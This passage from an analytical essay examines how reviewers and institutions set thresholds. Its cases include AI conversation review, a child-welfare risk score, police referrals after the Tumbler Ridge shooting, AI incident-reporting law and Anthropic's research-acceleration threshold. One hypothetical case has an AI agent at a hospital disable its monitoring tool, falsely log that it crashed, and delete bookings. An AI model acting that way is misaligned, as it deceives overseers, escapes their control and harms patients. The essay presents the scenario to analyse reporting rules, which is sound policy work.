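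The explanation is plausible. Someone who gets no feedback may notice that they keep answering "no" and start to say "yes" more often. Someone who does get feedback learns that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and becomes more cautious about saying "yes". A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had done the task with feedback first didn't widen the concept. They seem to have kept the threshold they had just learned.

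Feedback can't be the whole explanation. The students who sorted blood cells missed more cancerous cells when these were rare, even though they got no feedback during the main experiment. But they had received feedback in practice rounds, and the researchers told them the exact share of cancerous cells before each block, while Levari and colleagues' students knew at most that blue dots would become less common. Every cell also had a correct label, which some dots lacked because blue has no exact boundary.

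The widening effect has some support beyond the original experiments, including a replication by Lyu and colleagues. Sean Devine of McGill University and others also found that seeing many thin bodies changed women's judgments of normal body weight, as Dolan (2022) reports in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*. The ethics experiment still needs a direct replication. A FORRT page, *Prevalence-induced concept change*, proposes a replication of the 2018 paper and asks for collaborators.

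Reviewers of AI conversations could become stricter or more lenient over time. A reviewer who never learns how cases turned out is more like the students judging research proposals, and might start confirming milder and milder messages as threats when serious ones become rare. A reviewer who hears about successful appeals gets feedback about false alarms but almost none about misses, and might become too reluctant to act. Thresholds could also shift when a company improves its classifier. OpenAI's new image classifier, for example, should roughly double the share of flagged images in which reviewers find abuse.

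### Call screeners and the Allegheny risk score

A reviewer who sees the model's score before judging a case is less likely to make errors that are independent of the model's. Police officers often repeated the priority that a dispatch centre had given a call, and a risk score might influence a reviewer in the same way. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool despite evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

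In August 2016, the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score to help call screeners decide which reports to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or referred again, and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

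De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate. Screeners investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among cases that met the tool's criterion for a mandatory investigation. The screeners were clearly using the tool, but they investigated only 66% of the cases that it labelled mandatory.

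#### When the score was wrong

A technical fault had corrupted some of the tool's input data, so some of the scores that screeners saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. Screeners had investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label.

The reviewers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. The county provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the other cases in the same range. This suggests that many of the overrides were justified, but doesn't prove it, because the decision to provide services is another person's judgment and nobody knows what investigators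 would have found in the families who weren't investigated.

Overestimated scores were harder to spot. Except in the highest score range, screeners investigated cases with overestimated scores about as often as cases with correct scores. They therefore seem to have been better at correcting the tool's misses than its false alarms.

This is encouraging evidence for human review, but screeners were well placed to catch this fault. They could hear the call, which the tool could not use, and look up the correct records in the county's database. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners hired later would do as well. A reviewer who sees only the message a classifier has already read is much less likely to find the classifier's mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers also see the context, so they are in a better position to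 find them.

#### Workload and the number of cases

People may rely more on automated advice when they are short of time or the task is complex, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise. Checking all 5,085 flags in the two-stage example would take about 170 hours at two minutes each. A reviewer with half that time might trust the model's score to save time, which would make their errors more like the model's.

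Workload can also determine how many cases a team acts on. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the investigation rate in Allegheny stayed at 45% because the county investigates as many families as it has the resources for. If so, the tool mostly changed which families it investigated. If a company's investigators could take only 400 of the 100,000 items, its reviewers would have to use a threshold close to B's, which produces 396, even if the company's policy was as strict as A.

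#### Race and overrides

Overrides can also change which groups a tool affects most. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, reran an earlier study of the Allegheny tool with updated data from the county. The main result held. The tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did, and the workers used it in ways that reduced the inequality.

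*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found a benefit in the other direction. Giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The two findings are compatible, because the Allegheny study compares workers' decisions with those of the tool alone, while the experiment compares workers who have a score with workers who don't. De-Arteaga and colleagues found slightly fewer investigations of Black children and slightly more of White children after the Allegheny tool was introduced. A person and a tool may each correct some of the other's unfair decisions, but a company can't assume this without measuring it.

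### Approving the actions of AI agents

Some AI agents ask a person for approval before taking actions such as editing files, sending emails or making purchases. If the person must approve every action, rather than only those a model has flagged as suspicious, harmful actions may be extremely rare among those the person sees.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, Reviewer A would block about 309 harmless actions in every 1,000 and Reviewer B about 67. Few users would tolerate so many interruptions. If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless block, a reviewer with the same skill should use a cut-off of about 3.4, which would block almost no harmless actions but only 9% of harmful ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best cut-off is about 1.0, which would block 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones.

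A high approval rate can mean that people have stopped reading the requests, or that they are responding sensibly to the rarity of harm and the weak evidence they have. Either way, the approval step offers little protection. To approve fewer harmful actions without blocking more harmless ones, people need to be able to tell the two apart more easily, for instance by seeing exactly which files a command would delete. Someone who relies on the agent's own summary of a command is likely to share the agent's mistakes.

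A company could test users or employees by inserting requests it knows are harmful, much as DiagnosUs mixes in images with known answers. But if people learned which requests were tests, they might expect harm more often and lower their thresholds, as the labellers did with the 50% mix. The test would then measure how people perform when they are more alert than usual, though a company worried about missing harmful requests might welcome the extra alertness.

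### What Article 14 assumes about reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the article, they should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include some used for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Content moderation isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so much of the review of chatbot conversations probably falls outside the article.

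Under the 2024 Act, the article would apply to these listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The 2026 date still applies unless the European Parliament and the member states have adopted that change.

The article assumes that a person who understands a system and has the authority to override it will do so when it is wrong. The Allegheny screeners often did, using information the tool lacked. The article's reliance on awareness seems more doubtful. The students in Levari and colleagues' study shifted their judgments despite a warning, although they were trying to resist the effect of rarity, not the influence of a score.

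Article 14 also sets no limit on how many misses or false alarms an overseer may make. Reviewers A and B could both meet its requirements, although one confirms more than four times as many harmless items as the other.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. How much a second person adds depends on whether they make different mistakes from the first. If A and B made independent errors, requiring both to confirm each flag in the two-stage example would leave 58 harmful items and 103 harmless ones flagged. But in the original example they read every item identically and differ only in their cut-offs, so A would agree with everything B confirmed, leaving 62 harmful items and 334 harmless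 ones flagged, the same as with B alone.

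## Deciding when to refer an AI user to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia for breaking its rules on violence. The company considered telling the police but decided not to. About eight months later, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Politicians, lawyers and privacy advocates now disagree about how dangerous a user must seem before an AI company should call the police.

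### What OpenAI has stated about Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. The user later opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed it.

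*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) recounts how, on 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public, and passed it to the police. In *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a spokesman for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted the force after the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities earlier.

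In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the company not alerting police to the account banned the previous June. Daily Hive's *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge* (2026) quotes the apology.

### The dispute over who wanted to call the police

OpenAI's letter doesn't mention any disagreement among its staff. The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, reported that several employees urged senior leaders to alert the police, and that some thought the conversations showed an intent to commit real violence.

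According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, OpenAI also justified its decision by arguing that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police arrived unannounced at their door.

These explanations involve different judgments. One is about whether a user is planning an attack, and the other is about how much harm an unnecessary police visit does, which is a reason to set a higher threshold. The employees who wanted to call the police may have seen more danger than their superiors did, or they may have seen the same danger and thought an unnecessary visit less harmful. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has never published the conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company also refused to give them to the government of British Columbia.

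Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in the federal court in San Francisco. Families filed seven in April, people who had been at the school filed thirty on 2 September, and the province and the local school board filed one on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended alerting the RCMP, that the company's leaders refused, and that one phone call could have prevented the killings. According to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* for its claim that the leaders refused.

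The plaintiffs who sued on 2 September also allege that OpenAI's public relations team overruled the company's investigators. According to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), the families who sued in April had already suggested a motive, claiming that a call to the police would have exposed how many conversations about violence take place on ChatGPT.

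OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that neither the head of that team nor public relations played a role in the original decision. In his quoted statement, Kwon didn't directly say whether the investigators had recommended a referral, which matters more for judging the threshold.

No court has tested any of these claims. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, and has not yet responded to their substance. The province plans to amend its complaint once it obtains the chat logs, so it apparently wrote it without seeing the most important evidence.

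### How OpenAI changed its criterion

The wording of the old criterion varies between sources. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that reviewers might refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote about planning instead. A person can be a threat without making any plans, so a reviewer who looks for planning will refer fewer people.

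Under the revised criterion, OpenAI refers users who pose an "imminent and credible" risk to others even if they never mention a target, means or timing. O'Leary wrote that the company had made this change several months earlier with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and that it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025.

| What the reviewer must decide | Old criterion | Revised criterion |
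|---|---|---|
| Has the user stated a target, means and timing? | Apparently important | Not required |
| Is the danger credible? | Left to the reviewer | Left to the reviewer, who may have no stated plan to go on |
| Is it imminent? | Left to the reviewer | Left to the reviewer, who may have to guess the timing |

If OpenAI applied the old criterion strictly, users who described no plan were not referred, so reviewers didn't have to judge those who were menacing but vague. People tend to agree about things they can look up. The staff who tested the violence checklist, for example, agreed about whether a teenager had been violent. A strict rule about plans would probably have produced consistent decisions, but it would have missed attackers who kept their plans to themselves.

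The revised criterion should catch more of those attackers, but it also gives reviewers less to look up, so they may disagree more often about whom to refer. OpenAI has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, but the psychiatrists and other clinicians in earlier studies often disagreed about difficult ones too.

Imminence is particularly hard to judge. An attack eight months away isn't imminent in the everyday sense. If OpenAI would now refer the June account, either it uses the word more broadly or something in the conversations suggested that violence might come sooner. O'Leary gave this assurance knowing what the user had gone on to do. It would be more convincing if reviewers who didn't recognise the conversation had picked it out from a set of similar ones.

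Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when it had changed the criteria. "Several months" before late February suggests that the change came before the attack. If so, the company could have reread the cases it had decided under the old criteria, including this one. A lower threshold doesn't catch earlier misses without such a review, and O'Leary didn't say whether OpenAI had done one.

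### What 200 referrals can and can't show

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not say which agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or whether the number was rising.

According to O'Leary's letter, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If 500 million people used it that quarter, OpenAI referred about one in 2.5 million of them. Its threshold may be very high, dangerous users may be very rare, or its automated system may miss most of them. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would at least need to know how many accounts the reviewers considered and how many they decided not to refer.

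Outcomes matter just as much. The number of referred users who turned out to be harmless would give some idea of the false alarms. To estimate the missed cases, someone would have to check how many people who committed serious violence had discussed it with ChatGPT without being referred.

OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots and cites two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

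Those dates put the start of his detention around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter began, and he is not one of the 200. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but the arrest doesn't show whether he would have carried out the plan. Without the replies, it is harder to judge whether he was planning a crime or following the chatbot's lead.

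Reports of child exploitation are far more common than referrals for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or roughly 300 times the number of violence referrals. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about. Possessing it is already a crime, so a reviewer who finds it doesn't have to predict what the user will do next.

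The same page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. These went from the authorities to OpenAI, so they don't count as referrals.

OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to including referral counts by country.

### Looking for ten people among 100,000

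Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 flagged accounts, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Reviewer A refers 93.3% of the dangerous users and 30.9% of the others. Reviewer B, who is equally skilled but has a higher cut-off, refers 69.1% and 6.7%. These illustrative rates come from the earlier examples and do not describe any company's staff.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
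| Dangerous users referred | about 9 | about 7 |
| Other users referred | about 30,850 | about 6,680 |
| Referrals for each dangerous user found | about 3,300 | about 970 |

If A replaced B, the police would hear about two or three more of the ten dangerous users, along with about 24,000 more harmless ones, which is about 10,000 needless referrals for each additional dangerous user. A reviewer with the same skill would need a cut-off of about 2.9 to refer only about 200 people from this group, and would find two of the ten dangerous users.

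A deeper investigation after the first review would help. If A's referrals went to an investigator who worked at B's rates and made mistakes independent of A's, six dangerous users and about 2,060 others would remain. The police would still have to look into more than 300 people for each dangerous user.

Under the formula, B's cut-off makes sense if missing an attacker is about 3,700 times as bad as a needless referral, and A's makes sense if it is about 27,000 times as bad. The cut-off that produces 200 referrals corresponds to a ratio of only about 230. Many people would say that a school massacre is more than 3,700 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, so they might think B is too reluctant to call the police.

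But a referral's benefit is only the harm it would prevent. If the police could stop only one attack in ten after a referral, an attack would have to be 37,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify B's cut-off. A false alarm can also be much worse than a police visit. After school software flagged her joke, the Tennessee girl spent a night in a cell. The formula also doesn't account for how many referrals the police can handle. If 6,680 harmless people were in the queue with the seven dangerous ones, officers might not reach those seven in time.

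Better evidence would help much more than a different threshold. If reviewers had an ability of 4 instead of 2, they could use a threshold of 3 to find about eight of the ten dangerous users while referring only about 135 others. But they might not be able to get that evidence from conversations alone, however carefully they read them.

### The case for calling the police sooner

The police may know things that a reviewer at an AI company usually cannot check, such as whether a person owns guns or whether officers have visited the home before. In asking the court to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI argued that the case involves local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. An ambiguous conversation might look much more serious to someone who has the other records. A company therefore has good reason to refer a user at a lower probability of harm than it would require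 if it had to decide on its own how to intervene.

Banning a user is also a weak alternative to referral. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened another account. A ban may stop a company from helping someone plan an attack, but the company still hasn't warned anyone who could prevent it.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called OpenAI's revised criteria "cold comfort" for the town and asked for a national minimum threshold. He argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds, particularly when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has also asked for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds.

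Eby also said the attack could have been prevented, which is less certain. The police might have visited, found no grounds to act and left. The province's claim about one phone call depends on what officers would have found in June 2025 and on whether their visit would still have made a difference in February.

### The case for privacy and openness

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor who writes about internet policy, opposes a lower threshold. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argues that it would expose users to police investigations over private conversations and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The same logic could extend to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, since technology companies handle almost everything people write.

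Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the user to the police would have been better than only banning them. But he thinks people should judge OpenAI by its process and by whether the company followed it. This is a fair standard for a single decision, because even a good process will sometimes miss an attacker. It is less useful for judging the threshold, because a company can follow its process and still have set the threshold badly.

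The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that mandatory reporting would mean surveillance on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It also argues that calling the police is a last resort, useful only when harm is imminent, and that safer product design could prevent some of these situations.

Some users reacted angrily when they learned that OpenAI might pass conversations to the police. Futurism quotes a software developer who compared the practice to the government surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. It also notes that Altman had called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. If people with violent thoughts stop discussing them with chatbots, reviewers will have fewer warnings to act on, and chatbots will have fewer chances to steer them towards help. Nobody knows how many would stop,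 but it would probably depend on how often they heard about needless referrals.

Geist would instead start by requiring companies to publish their standards for referrals, along with annual totals of what they pass to governments and the police. If those standards then looked too strict, the government could develop uniform requirements that balance safety against privacy. Eby and Geist disagree about whether Canada should lower the threshold, but both could support a public standard that applies to every company.

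In a related argument to Bond, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objected that the only people who examine these safety systems are those who make money from them. An independent body with access to the rejected cases could check whether reviewers apply a standard consistently, which nobody can do from a published policy.

Someone planning an attack could read detailed published criteria and avoid the phrases that lead to a referral. A general standard reveals less, but it leaves more to the reviewer's judgment. "Imminent and credible" is about as vague as "reasonable suspicion", a term American paediatricians disagreed about widely. If every company in Canada adopted the same phrase, their reviewers could still apply very different thresholds.

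### Therapists and the duty to protect

The province's claim that OpenAI should have warned the police relies on a 1976 California Supreme Court decision, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a student at Berkeley told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the therapist could have worked out who she was. At the therapist's request, the campus police briefly detained the student, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

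The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The facts of the case also show that a call to the police may not be enough.

Sharma points out that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. The comparison is strongest if OpenAI's reviewers concluded that the user was dangerous, as the lawsuits allege. Like the therapist, the company would then have known something that the potential victims did not. Both can also argue that people speak more freely when they expect confidentiality, an argument that the majority in *Tarasoff* rejected.

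A company's reviewer differs from a therapist in important ways, though. A therapist meets the patient, can ask what they meant, and sees a limited number of people, whereas the reviewer reads the messages of a stranger whom software has picked out from millions. A court can also judge a therapist's assessment by the profession's standards, however much individual therapists disagree. There is no comparable profession for reviewing chatbot conversations for threats.

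*Tarasoff* also concerned a victim whom the therapist could identify. California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's revised criterion is broader because it does not require the user to mention a target. It is still unknown whether the Tumbler Ridge shooter mentioned a target to ChatGPT.

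Canada's Supreme Court considered a related question in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A psychiatrist working for a defence lawyer had concluded that the lawyer's client was likely to attack women in one part of Vancouver. The court allowed disclosure when the risk to an identifiable person or group is clear, the likely harm is death or serious injury, and the danger is imminent. It permitted the psychiatrist to speak but didn't create a general duty to do so.

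The court also said that "imminent" need not mean soon. A prisoner's threat to kill someone on release three years later could qualify if it was convincing enough. In that sense, an attack eight months away could be imminent. A reviewer who takes the word to mean "within days" would refer far fewer people than one who follows the court, although both would be applying OpenAI's published criterion.

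The lawsuit may also affect how closely companies look for threats. The province claims that OpenAI publicly committed to detecting and referring threats and then did so carelessly. If courts accept this argument but find no general duty to warn, a company that never promises to look for violent users might face less liability than one that looks and makes mistakes. A clear legal duty on all companies would remove that advantage, but it would encourage companies to refer doubtful cases to protect themselves.

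### What Canada's proposed law would require

Canadian privacy law doesn't require companies to tell the police about troubling behaviour, Global News reports. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, but it is not yet law. A House of Commons committee was due to begin hearings in the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*).

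As introduced, Canada's Bill C-34 doesn't settle when an AI company should call the police. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* criticises the government for leaving that to later regulations. The bill would require chatbot operators to have emergency measures for users in crisis. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* reports that operators would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds in such situations. Unless the regulations set a minimum standard for reporting, a company could apparently meet a duty to disclose its threshold while keeping it very high.

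The new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), some breaches would be offences punishable by a fine of up to 5% of the company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. The Commission would have to publish draft regulations for comment before adopting them, so even if the bill passes quickly, a national referral threshold could take much longer.

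The minister responsible for the bill cited Tumbler Ridge before the committee. But most of the disputes MediaPolicy.ca describes concern the definition of hateful content and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Police referrals have received much less attention.

The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) would set more specific rules for social media companies. They would have to disclose any criteria they use to decide whether to notify the police of content that suggests someone may kill or seriously injure another person. They would also have to tell the Commission how many notifications they made, which agencies they notified and the circumstances. The public version of this information would leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm a criminal investigation.

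These rules would give the public a count of referrals and the Commission some idea of why companies made them. They don't specifically require companies to report how many cases their staff considered and decided not to refer, or what the police found. The regulations could require both.

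## Deciding when an AI incident or capability requires action

When an AI company refers a user to the police, it is reporting someone else's conduct, but European and Californian law also require it to report certain kinds of harm involving its own models. Developers' safety policies call for a similar judgment about models that have not harmed anyone but may now be capable of it.

### Two legal definitions

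The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists what counts as a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53. Either loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls counts unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The statute adds that the deception must show a materially increased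 catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

| Rule | Incident | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
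| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed the EU code, which has applied since August 2025. The European Commission is due to start enforcing it in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

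### One incident under both laws

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an AI agent, built on a Californian company's model, to tidy up its ambulance bookings. The developer's monitoring tool keeps interrupting the agent, so the agent switches the tool off and writes in the log that it crashed. The agent then deletes 40 bookings that it takes for duplicates. Staff notice three hours later. A man with heart failure reaches a specialist unit late and dies the next day, though his doctors think he would probably have died anyway.

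| Question | Reason to say yes | Reason to say no |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Did the agent indirectly lead to the death? | The delay reduced his chances | He would probably have died anyway |
| EU: Was the disruption serious and irreversible? | Nobody can give patients back the lost hours | Staff restored the bookings the same day |
| SB 53: Did a loss of control cause the death? | The agent disabled a tool meant to restrain it | It was doing its assigned task, badly |
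| SB 53: Did the model deceive its developer? | The log entry was false | It may have misread an error message |
| SB 53: Did this show a materially increased catastrophic risk? | A model that hides this could hide worse | Only one hospital's bookings were at stake |
| SB 53: Is there still an imminent risk? | Other hospitals use the same model | This agent is now switched off |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. For example, engineers might establish from the agent's records whether it had information showing that the tool was working. Other disagreements would remain after any investigation. Two assessors could agree that a prompt transfer would have given the man a 20% chance of living, and still disagree about whether losing that chance means the agent "led to" his death. Two assessors who want to report to the EU might also choose different deadlines, because the deadline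 is two days for a disruption of infrastructure and ten days for a death.

The company's own interests could also shift its threshold. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million under SB 53. Suppose a report costs the company $50,000 in staff time and bad publicity, and the company considers only money. If regulators discovered every failure and always imposed the maximum fine, it would report any event with at least a 5% chance of meeting the definition. If they discovered only one failure in ten, that threshold would rise to 50%.

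If the man had arrived late but unharmed, the loss of control would no longer count under SB 53. The company would have to report only if it decided that the false log entry was deception and that it showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The law therefore relies on the most debatable questions in the table to decide whether companies must report events that could be early signs of a later disaster.

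### Clear triggers and near misses

Aviation rules leave less to the assessor's judgment. In the US, an injury counts as fatal if it causes death within 30 days of the accident, and as serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital. Operators must also immediately report listed events, such as a fire in flight, even if no one is hurt. A comparable rule for AI might require a report whenever an agent disables a monitoring tool. The Lyon assessors would then not need to agree on the agent's motives or the man's chances.

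Such a list covers trivial events and omits dangers its writers didn't foresee. The rule might not apply to an agent that left the monitoring tool running but fed it false data.

Aviation also collects reports of near misses. NASA runs a confidential system that receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, which gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. An AI company deciding whether to report the Lyon agent has no such incentive if nobody was hurt.

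Low reporting thresholds produce many reports to review. England's former national system for patient safety incidents received more than two million reports a year, and about seven in ten recorded no harm. Spending ten minutes on each report would occupy about 200 full-time staff. The totals are also hard to interpret, because a hospital that reports more incidents may be more dangerous or may have a lower threshold for reporting.

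### A threshold for faster AI research

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 includes one for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worries that such models could make the other dangers listed in the policy develop very quickly.

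The policy treats this threshold as met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two main conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the fastest rate it sustained without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

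#### The August report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said a figure above 2 was plausible.

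METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

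The two organisations saw the same figures and reached nearly the same number, but they disagreed about whether an uncertain estimate just short of 2 should count as meeting the threshold. Anthropic's policy specifies how fast progress must be, but not how sure the company must be that it has reached that speed.

#### What METR found in November

METR's staff also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. On the main benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

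That interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. By the cost formula, that is enough to act on if a miss is at least one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm here means paying for security and outside review too early, and a miss means running very capable models without them. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher, which is a good reason to treat the threshold as crossed before the estimate reaches 2.

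People also disagreed about the evidence. METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

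More data could narrow these differences, but outsiders can't see most of what exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even the people who saw the evidence were uncertain, because much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

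METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus. The policy requires only that the doubling of progress be "substantially attributable" to automation. If progress has doubled, 80% of the increase seems ample for that, even though AI alone would have raised the rate to only 1.8 times the old one.

#### Observed or expected

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. That same week, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed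 in its current models.

Cotra and Anthropic thus reached the same decision from different assessments, since the policy accepts either basis. But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead the company should look. In August, with the central estimate already just below 2, someone might well have expected a doubling within a year but perhaps not within a month. Anthropic could have avoided this ambiguity by naming a date by which it must expect the doubling to occur.

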